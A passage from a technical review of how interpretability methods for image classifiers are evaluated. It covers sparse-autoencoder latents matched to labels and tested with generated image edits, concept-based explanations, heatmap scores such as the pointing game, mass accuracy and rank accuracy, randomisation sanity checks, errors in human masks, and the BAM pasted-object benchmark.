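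The SAEs were trained on image embeddings from two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2 (the latter trained on images without labels). They had between 128 and 4,096 latents and came in four designs. TopK keeps the 32 highest activations for each image. BatchTopK keeps the highest activations across a whole batch, so some images use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. On CUB with CLIP, coalitions (small groups of latents) always scored higher than single latents, but every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain much attribute information that small groups of latents do not isolate.

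### Pairs of images that differ in one thing

A latent that matches a label well may be responding to something that often appears alongside the labelled object. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) estimates that about 75% of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% are underwater. In a collection with few other beaches, a latent for sand would match the label "turtle" well. Removing the turtle from an image and leaving the sand would show whether the latent depends on the turtle.

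Klotz and colleagues did this on a large scale with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs. To make synCUB, they gave Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They told it to redraw the first bird with that attribute while keeping its identity, pose and background. They took the bird species and attributes from SUB, an earlier benchmark of generated bird images for testing models that predict through named concepts. This test requires images of the same bird before and after a change, which SUB doesn't have. The final synCUB has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

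To make synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues used Flux2 to remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene, such as all the umbrellas. They didn't add objects because the results would often be implausible, for example a car in place of a table. The set has 2,534 image pairs and covers 79 of COCO's 80 object categories.

They then run both images of each pair through the network and the SAE. A coalition gets +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the coalitions matched to the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those matched to the removed one. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is the difference:

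$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If an edit changes a belly from plain to striped, and the "striped" coalition switches on while the "plain" coalition switches off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. A coalition that switches at random scores about zero on average. The synCOCO edits add nothing, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero and the maximum is 1. Scores on the two datasets are therefore on different scales.

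### Trained, untrained and random

Before comparing SAEs, Klotz and colleagues checked which scores can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. Three existing scores had trouble with this:

- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It changed little between the three conditions on either dataset.
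- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled attributes. It separated the conditions on COCO but not on CUB.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the original embedding are still neighbours in the SAE's activations. It fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The CKNNA result makes some sense because random directions preserve distances between points fairly well, so an untrained SAE can keep neighbours together without having any interpretable latents. The comparison also puts MS and FMS at a slight disadvantage, because their designers intended them for individual latents and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over a whole SAE. Still, many researchers use such averages to choose between SAEs, and an average that hardly changes when the weights are random is not much use for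 that.

MATCHScore fell clearly in both control conditions, untrained SAEs and random activations, even without the subtraction. TAPAScore distinguished the controls best, dropping to nearly zero in both.

### Larger dictionaries

The two scores often disagree about how large a dictionary should be. With CLIP embeddings, the results were:

| SAE design | Label matching on CUB | Response to edits on synCUB | Response to edits on synCOCO |
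|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 latents | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows label matching | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows label matching | peaks at 2,048, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | rises up to 4,096 after a dip at 256 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, label matching improved with dictionary size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Most of the largest dictionaries responded less well to edits, but label matching alone would give a researcher no reason to avoid them.

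Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across all their SAEs. On synCUB, the correlation was positive for every matching method and highest for FBMP with $\beta = 0.5$. On synCOCO, it was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. Agreement with labels is therefore weak evidence that a latent encodes the concept, and on complex scenes it may not help rank SAEs. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using dictionaries of moderate size.

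The recommendation about size may not generalise. CUB is small, so a dictionary of 4,096 has about one latent for every three photographs. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction on CUB's test images got worse as dictionaries grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. A larger training set might move the peak. Overfitting explains the COCO results less well, because reconstruction kept improving there while the response to edits declined. The effect of size also depends on the network. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and the largest Matryoshka dictionaries responded best on synCUB.

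Klotz and colleagues call the response to image edits "causal alignment", but they measure a change in the latent, not in the network's output.

### Whether the edits change only one thing

Generated edits often go wrong, so Klotz and colleagues trained classifiers on the original photographs to flag suspicious pairs, then inspected pairs by eye. For synCOCO, they inspected all 2,504 pairs that passed the classifier and rejected 903 (36%), mostly because part of the object remained.

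For synCUB, Klotz and colleagues inspected only the flagged pairs, about 54% of the total, and removed 130. In a later blind check of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. Klotz and colleagues conclude that roughly 10% of the dataset may be faulty. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the 130 removed pairs were only 8% of those flagged, whereas the blind reviewers rejected 20.7%.

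Most of these faults would make the scores too low. If the stripes never appear, a good latent for stripes has nothing to respond to. An edit that succeeds but also changes something else is more worrying. If Flux2 paints spots on the wings as well as the breast, a latent for spotted wings passes the test for spotted breasts.

Klotz and colleagues looked for such side effects by measuring how often coalitions matched to untouched attributes switched on or off. The average rate was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but on synCUB about one in five of these coalitions changed when it should have stayed the same. Either the latents respond to more than their labels suggest or the edits change more than intended, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. A useful control would be to have the generator redraw each photograph without any requested change.

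The classifiers also did worse on edited images than on the originals, with F1 falling from 0.58 to 0.42 on CUB and from 0.63 to 0.42 on COCO. Some of this drop presumably comes from failed edits and some from unfamiliar image statistics, which could also affect SAE latents.

### Where in the image a latent is active

Outlined regions can show whether a latent responds to the turtle or the beach without image editing, because a latent for sand is active outside the turtle's outline. Choi and Lim trained an SAE on CLIP's representations of small image patches, so each latent produces a coarse 16 × 16 map of where it is active. For each of 150 classes in ADE20K, they chose the latent whose map best matched the human masks on training images and tested it on 2,000 other images.

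Choi and Lim use AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Guessing gives a score equal to the share of true pixels, usually far below 0.5. The latents averaged 0.399, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for the attention maps of LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, two models that describe images in text. The comparison favors the latents, because Choi and Lim used human masks to select them but only class names to obtain the attention maps. The latents did best on large regions such as lakes and worse on small objects, for which the grid is too coarse.

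Choi and Lim also tested whole-image labels in six datasets, again with one latent per label. The mean F1 was 0.72, ranging from 0.55 for emotions to 0.83 for objects. Single latents can be fairly good detectors, but the gain from combining them depends on the SAE. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the one or five most informative latents, a method known as sparse probing. They compared six SAE designs and their own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every image. Mean AUPRC across six image datasets, using CLIP embeddings, ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 with one latent and from 0.46 to 0.57 with five. One design rose from 0.24 to 0.50, so one-to-one matching would have given it a misleadingly low score.

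These scores also don't show whether a second training run would find the same latents. ConSDL's dictionaries agreed 17.6% better on average across random starting points than the SAEs' did (35.9% better for the activations), but its probing scores were about the same.

Knowing where a latent is active isn't enough to tell which property of that region it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Activation to Intervention* with two latents that are active on nearly the same regions of the same images. One represents the presence of a pattern and the other represents its density, but perfect masks would give both latents the same score. Gu and colleagues therefore strengthen or weaken a latent and use a decoder to turn the altered representation back into an image, so that a person can see what changes.

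To test whether the reconstructed images help, they gave a language model examples of a latent's behaviour and had it predict which of two new photographs would activate the latent more. On a dataset of North American birds, using embeddings from DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), the model was right 73.0% of the time when the examples were photographs that activate the latent strongly and weakly. Adding the reconstructed images raised this to 74.8%. The reconstructions helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, but only slightly. The interventions were also imprecise. For latents of individual patches, they changed the latent in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

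### Important concepts that are missing from the image

Some researchers build named concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first computes a value for each concept, such as "white throat", and then predicts the class from a weighted sum of these values. The post-hoc version finds a direction for each concept in an existing network, using about a hundred images with the concept and a hundred without. Because the prediction uses a weighted sum, it is easy to list the concepts that contributed most.

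Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used CUB to check whether those concepts were present in the photograph. The concept with the largest contribution was present in only 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of correctly classified ones. When they ranked concepts by value, ignoring the weights, the top concept was present 84.3% of the time. So the concepts with the highest values usually correspond to visible attributes, but the classifier often relies on other concepts.

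Part of this may not be an error, because a concept with a negative value and a negative weight makes a positive contribution. The absence of a white throat can therefore count in favour of a species with a black one. The test treats this as a missing concept, although "no white throat" would be a good reason.

In their second test, they took a concept such as "grey leg" and checked whether the point that CUB records for the leg fell within the most active twelfth of the concept's heatmap. For the most important concept, it did so 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region of that size placed at random. When they enlarged the region to half the image, the figure rose to 59.0%, compared with 50% for random placement. The heatmap for "grey leg" on a white-breasted nuthatch covered the whole bird. Such a concept may still help predict the species, but its name is misleading.

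The failure here is one of naming. The model really does compute its output from these values and weights, so the list of contributions is accurate even when the names aren't. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, study the opposite problem, that of plausible but unfaithful explanations. Their measure, SURF, needs no concept labels. It multiplies each concept's activation $c_k$ by its stated importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for class $i$, adds the results and compares the sum with the model's real score for the class:

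$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_k$$

One version of the error compares the raw scores. The other converts them into probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ and takes half the sum of their absolute differences, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

There is no independent ground truth for faithfulness, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The first used the weights of the model's own last layer, so it was perfectly faithful. The second kept the concept directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. SURF's probability errors for the three were 0, 0.862 and 0.883, which matches the known order. An older measure ignored importances, so it gave the second explanation a perfect score. Another gave the entirely random explanation better scores than the perfect one.

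They then used a network that classifies objects to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels. An SAE had the lowest probability error, at 0.195, while the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this difference, since one method picked the same class as the model 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628.

Kumar and Ahuja avoid the common test of deleting a concept and checking whether the output falls, because it is unclear how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and because the altered input may be unlike the network's training data. Klotz and colleagues' edits have both problems to a lesser degree. SURF is limited in a different way, since it works only for the last layer, where the output is a simple weighted sum of the activations.

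SURF also can't detect a wrongly named concept. The last layer of a concept bottleneck model is already a weighted sum of concept values, so its SURF error would be zero even if every concept had the wrong name. Tests with labels and tests of faithfulness therefore detect different faults, and an explanation such as "the model chose this species because of the white throat" needs to pass both.

### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

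Several of the mismatches that Klotz and colleagues inspected reflect problems with the labels more than with the latents. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched coalition showed orange birds without the label, because the orange was on the underparts. The SAE had apparently learned "orange", for which CUB has no label independent of body part. For "striped breast", one of the top images was mislabelled. Other mismatches were real failures. None of the top images for "purple underparts", a rare attribute, had purple underparts, and the latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

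A low F1 score can mean that the latent is broader than the label, that it tracks something associated with the label, or that the annotators made mistakes, and the score alone cannot distinguish these cases. TAPAScore uses the coalitions chosen with the same labels, so poor labels make it unreliable too.

Latents can also be more specific than the labels. Choi and colleagues found one SAE latent that responded to beer-related objects in general, while ConSDL had five related latents for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. A ConSDL latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including latents for fur, tails and muzzle shapes. COCO's only label for these is "dog", so a latent for retriever muzzles would have high precision for that label but very low recall, and a coalition limited to three latents might never cover all the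 dogs. A more detailed dictionary can therefore score worse than a less detailed one, even if every latent in it has a clear meaning.

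## Scoring heatmaps against object masks

Researchers also use object masks to score heatmaps. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image led to the model's output, so its score depends on what the model relies on as well as on the attribution method.

### From a heatmap to a score

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest value in the heatmap. If that pixel lies inside the mask of the target class, the method scores a hit, and its accuracy is the share of attempts that are hits. Medical studies often call this the hit rate.

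A single pixel is a small basis for a grade, so other scores use the whole heatmap. The energy version of the pointing game, which the designers of Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) used, computes the share of all the heat that falls inside the object's bounding box. Mass accuracy is the same share for the exact mask. Rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, define the last two as

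$$D_{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M_1} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}, \qquad D_{rank} = \frac{|M_1 \cap E_k|}{k}$$

Here $E_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, $M_1$ is the set of pixels in the mask, $k$ is the number of pixels in $M_1$, and $E_k$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest heatmap values. Mass accuracy only makes sense if no heatmap value is negative.

Take a heatmap of 16 pixels in which the object occupies the four pixels in bold:

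| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **4** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The highest value, 7, is just below the object, so the heatmap fails the pointing game. The object contains 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 of the 25 units of heat, which gives a mass accuracy of 0.60. The energy version gives the same result because this object fills its bounding box. Three of the four highest pixels (7, 6, 4 and 3) lie on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. IoU requires a cutoff. It is 0.40 if pixels of 4 or more count as marked, and 0.67 if pixels of 2 or more do.

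If the 7 were a 5, the miss would become a hit, while mass accuracy would rise only to 0.65 and rank accuracy would stay the same. The scores also have different chance levels. A uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of 0.25 here, because the object covers a quarter of the image, but 0.80 if the object covered four fifths of it.

### What these tests ranked highly

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses the pointing game to compare attribution methods on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO. The paper's own method, extremal perturbations, searches for the region of a given size that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred. RISE, an earlier method, covers the image with many random patterns and weights each pattern by its effect on the output. The other methods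 in the table pass information back from the output to the image. The table shows each method's percentage of hits with two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50.

| Method | PASCAL, VGG16 | PASCAL, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 68.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
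| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

The first row is a baseline that uses the centre of the image as its guess, without any network. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so on PASCAL this baseline beats deconvolution and comes within seven points of the plain gradient on VGG16, which makes a score of 70% on PASCAL very weak evidence that a method works.

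The ranking also changes with the network. Contrastive excitation backpropagation gained almost 11 points on PASCAL when ResNet50 replaced VGG16, while the plain gradient lost four. The photographs and masks were the same, so the score must depend partly on the classifier.

The score also depends on practical choices. Extremal perturbations produce regions without a highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the regions for several sizes and blurred the result. They used smaller sizes for COCO because its objects are smaller.

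*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) applied such tests to medicine, using the CheXlocalize outlines. It compared seven attribution methods with radiologists who had outlined the same findings independently. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but all seven matched the reference outlines significantly less well than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

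Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concluded from the study that heatmaps may not be ready for medical use. That is a reasonable warning to doctors who expect a heatmap to show where the disease is, but a weaker argument against the attribution methods. If a classifier detects a collapsed lung from something elsewhere in the X-ray, its heatmap should miss the lung.

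### The same Grad-CAM on three networks

Baniecki and colleagues tested this objection by keeping the attribution method fixed and changing the network. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional classifier, to recognise 14 labels in chest X-rays. They then made two further versions by fine-tuning it on the test images of CheXlocalize, with a loss that has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \lVert E(x) - M(x) \rVert^2$$

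The first part rewards correct classification. The second penalises the difference between the heatmap $E(x)$, scaled from 0 to 1, and the radiologists' mask $M(x)$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. For the other version, they replaced $M(x)$ with $1 - M(x)$, which rewards heatmaps that cover everything except the finding. They scored all three networks on the validation images.

| Finding | Network | AUROC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
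|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | fine-tuned towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | fine-tuned away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | fine-tuned towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | fine-tuned away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For atelectasis, Grad-CAM scores poorly on the original network and about five times better on a network that is no more accurate. For the enlarged cardiomediastinum, it looks excellent on one network and useless on another, although the two classify equally well. Grad-CAM itself was the same in every row, so the score depends on both the network and the method, and a low score on one network isn't enough to reject the method.

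The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned networks rely on different regions or classify much as before, with gradients that have changed in ways that move the heatmap. The second possibility is serious because Heo, Joo and Moon, whom Baniecki and colleagues cite, deliberately altered networks' heatmaps without a loss of accuracy. Covering the collapsed part of the lung in each X-ray would help to decide between the two. If the output fell equally in both networks, the fine-tuning would have changed mainly what Grad-CAM shows.

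A network could also learn to move its heatmaps without locating anything. The central chest is in roughly the same place in every X-ray, so a heatmap that always highlighted the middle would often hit an enlarged cardiomediastinum. This may be partly why the hit rate for that finding was so easy to raise to 0.93, though Baniecki and colleagues did not test this.

They repeated the experiment with twelve combinations of three networks and four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They trained each combination once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on radiology images. This time they measured the gap in mass and rank accuracy between the version fine-tuned towards the masks and the one fine-tuned away from them.

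The gaps were much smaller than the swings in Grad-CAM's hit rate. The largest were for SmoothGrad on a Swin transformer without pretraining, at 0.174 for mass accuracy and 0.243 for rank accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.724 and 0.723. For DenseNet, no gap exceeded 0.06. Model accuracy was sometimes affected too. With integrated gradients on a DenseNet without pretraining, the AUROC was 0.759 in one direction and 0.605 in the other. Fine-tuning worked badly for layer-wise relevance propagation and did not converge in one case, so the small gaps for that method are not evidence that it resists manipulation.

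Baniecki and colleagues also conclude that pretraining makes the combinations harder to manipulate. Their regression supports this for rank accuracy, but the effect on mass accuracy is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.15). They trained each network with only one random seed. They left Grad-CAM out of the larger comparison because it is specific to convolutional networks, so the most dramatic result comes from one architecture and two findings.

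### High scores that do not depend on the model

A high score is no more reliable as evidence, because a method that outlined the main object in every picture, whatever the classifier did, would score well on photographs with one clear subject. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for such methods by destroying what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down block by block. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on small networks trained on digits and clothing.

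The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation did not change on any network, even with every weight randomised. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones. But the signs were scrambled almost immediately, so the correlation of the signed values dropped to about zero. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input (minus the baseline), so the input image remains visible even when the gradient is random.

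In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits.

They used a very simple network to explain why outlines appear without learning. It applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ to the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

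$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, $a$ is the same at every pixel and so is the gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This holds for a random filter too. The network's architecture is enough to produce something like an edge detector, and edges often coincide with the outline of the object.

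In Fong and colleagues' pointing game results, guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient in three of the four columns, even though it fails the randomisation test and the plain gradient passes. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives little reason to treat a high hit rate as evidence of faithfulness. Extremal perturbations did well on both tests, as their heatmaps changed clearly when Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16.

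### How far to trust the randomisation test

Later work has also found problems with this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. The researchers made pictures containing both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its heatmaps for a random network looked different, so it passed the test. In an ordinary photograph with a single subject, a trained network and an edge detector may highlight the same thing, so a test that compares them will find little difference.

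Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact for most of the test, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues. The lower layers still process the image as before, and channels with large activations still tend to contribute strongly to the output. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites this criticism in leaving out SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between two images, because its scores can remain misleadingly high.

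The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of VGG16 left the heatmaps of one method, SplitLRP, almost unchanged by rank correlation (about 1.00) and by the similarity of their local edge directions (about 0.99). Only SSIM, which the other study had dropped, showed a change, at 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a heatmap built into a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the heatmap appeared to clearly fail the test by cosine similarity to the original (0.963), but its most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

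Passing the randomisation tests is also easy, since a method that drew new random noise every time would change completely when the weights changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Because the similarity scores disagree so much, passing on any single score may not even be necessary. Still, if a heatmap stays the same by every measure after full randomisation, that is a good reason to disregard its hit rate.

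### What masks can establish

Masks are still useful, because plausibility matters in its own right. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, want heatmaps to be both faithful and consistent with human reasoning. They describe a classifier trained on lung scans in which every image with a nodule carries a watermark. A faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark and score badly against the nodule mask. Even though the attribution method had worked perfectly, the low score would be useful to a hospital about to use the classifier, because the classifier detects watermarks rather than nodules. Baniecki and colleagues also recommend mask scores for grading a complete system whose purpose is to agree with experts.

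There is some evidence that plausible heatmaps help users. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM had a pointing-game accuracy of 0.91 and a mean IoU of 0.72 against radiologists' masks. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then read them again with heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. However, familiarity with the images could explain part of both gains. A fairer trial would give half of the readers the heatmaps first.

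Some studies ask clinicians to judge plausibility directly. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave chest X-ray heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5, although they noticed the heatmap responding to an artefact in 9% of cases. All 100 heatmaps came from correctly classified images, so the average doesn't measure how convincing the heatmaps are when the diagnosis is wrong and a very convincing one could do harm.

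Masks can support a claim about faithfulness too, if independent evidence shows that the model relies on the object. If painting out a ship changes the output and replacing the sea does not, a heatmap that covers only the sea is wrong.

Even then, the model may need only part of the object. When Fong and colleagues searched for small regions that preserve the class score, a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk came first. For one picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image produced a higher score than keeping all of it. A heatmap that lit up only the tusk could be completely faithful. It would win the pointing game and have a mass accuracy of 1, but its IoU with the elephant would be low. Its rank accuracy would probably suffer too, because it is calculated from as many top-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the elephant. The pointing game and mass accuracy are therefore fairer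 tests here, provided the researchers compare the scores with those of a centre guess and an even heatmap.

Establishing what the model relies on is itself difficult. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour tested six methods on a network that outlines buildings in aerial images. When they masked every pixel except those Grad-CAM had highlighted, the network labelled 73% of the non-building pixels as building, compared with 1.4% on intact images. The masked images were presumably too unlike the network's training data to reveal much about how it processes ordinary images.

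### Errors in the masks

Suppose the annotator had drawn the mask for the small heatmap above one pixel too low, so that it covered the values 3, 2, 7 and 0. The pointing game would then count a hit instead of a miss, but mass accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 and rank accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50.

How common such errors are depends on the kind of object. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Mask Fidelity*, audited 10,731 pairs of an image and a class in ten datasets of aerial and satellite images. They compared each human mask with the mask of a segmentation model, without assuming that either was correct. For each mask $M$ they made one copy of the image in which everything outside the mask was blurred and another in which everything inside it was. RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for aerial images, then estimated the probability $P$ of the class $c$ in each copy:

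$$F(M) = P(c \mid \text{inside visible}) - P(c \mid \text{outside visible})$$

A good mask should contain the evidence for the class and leave none outside. The model's mask scored higher in 56.6% of pairs. On one dataset it scored higher for 84.6% of cars and 75.2% of buildings, but on others it did so for only 35.4% of farmland and 23.5% of urban land. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how people annotate. Annotators simplify the crisp outlines of buildings, whereas the borders of farmland depend partly on conventions that aren't visible in the image.

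These percentages aren't error rates, and the score detects some faults much better than others. When Cao and colleagues deliberately damaged the human masks, the original scored better than a shifted copy in 82% of cases, but better than a shrunken copy in only 63% and an enlarged one in 54%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the original masks may have been too small, in which case enlarging them would be an improvement, but the score is clearly weak on exact boundaries.

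Stronger support comes from three human experts who compared pairs of masks without knowing which was which. The score agreed with their majority in 81% of 279 cases, with 89.3% agreement for man-made objects and 70.5% for land cover. So human masks of buildings and roads in these datasets are probably often worse than a good model's. The audit does not cover everyday photographs, where the best comparable evidence is the ADE20K expert's inconsistent relabelling.

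Part of the disagreement comes from how people chose the labels, not from error. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that people construct every ground truth through choices they could have made differently. One of their examples is a classifier of the surface of Mars, which reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain. When the investigators sorted the same pixels into five broader types, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what they are used for.

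Similar choices affect the masks used to grade heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues count a lung nodule as positive if at least half of the radiologists marked it, and a stricter rule would remove some masks. For photographs of cats and dogs, they use the outline of the whole animal in place of a human explanation. A person asked to justify the label "cat" might point to the ears, but a heatmap that highlights only the ears would score lower because it misses the rest of the animal.

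### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use mask scores widely, but more of them now report other tests as well. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared smaller and larger networks of the same families and found that larger ones do not reliably produce heatmaps that match the masks better. In further tests on photographs of pets, randomising the networks layer by layer changed the heatmaps moderately to strongly. Shuffling the pixels of the input, which destroys the animal, changed most gradient-based heatmaps only slightly, which a mask score would not have revealed.

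Given the results of Baniecki and colleagues, it is sensible to keep the methods fixed and vary the networks, since this treats the score as a property of the method and network together. It does not explain why a larger network scores no better. The larger network might rely more on the background or on a smaller part of the animal, or the attribution method might work less well on it.

Papers also still use the score for its older purpose, to show that one kind of explanation is better than another. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) builds the explanation into the classifier by working patch by patch, and compares its hit rate on CheXlocalize with those of attribution methods applied to a conventional network. The two networks classify the ten CheXlocalize findings almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.908. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the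 DenseNets discussed earlier were also almost equally accurate, yet their hit rates for atelectasis ranged from 0.03 to 0.58.

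## Images and vision models built with a known answer

When a heatmap misses the object, a mask alone can't show whether the attribution method failed or the classifier relied on something else. Several groups have tried to remove this ambiguity by constructing images in which they know which part can predict the label. Others have also set the network's weights by hand.

### Objects pasted into scenes

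Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced a dataset called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears equally often in every scene, with 100,000 images in all. Each image has an object label and a scene label, so Yang and Kim could train two ResNet-50 classifiers on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. They then removed either the scene or the object and measured accuracy, where guessing would give 10%:

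| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

This is good evidence that each classifier uses the intended cue, because it comes from the trained networks themselves. But it shows only that a pasted dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier. It doesn't establish what score any pixel should get.

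Yang and Kim derived three scores from this design. The first is the average heat on the object for the object classifier minus the average for the scene classifier. The second is how often, for the scene classifier alone, the pasted object gets less heat than the piece of scene it covers; a random region would get less about half the time. For the third, they added a dog-like patch to a scene, with the patch optimised so that the output hardly changed, and counted how often the heat in that area changed by less than 10%.

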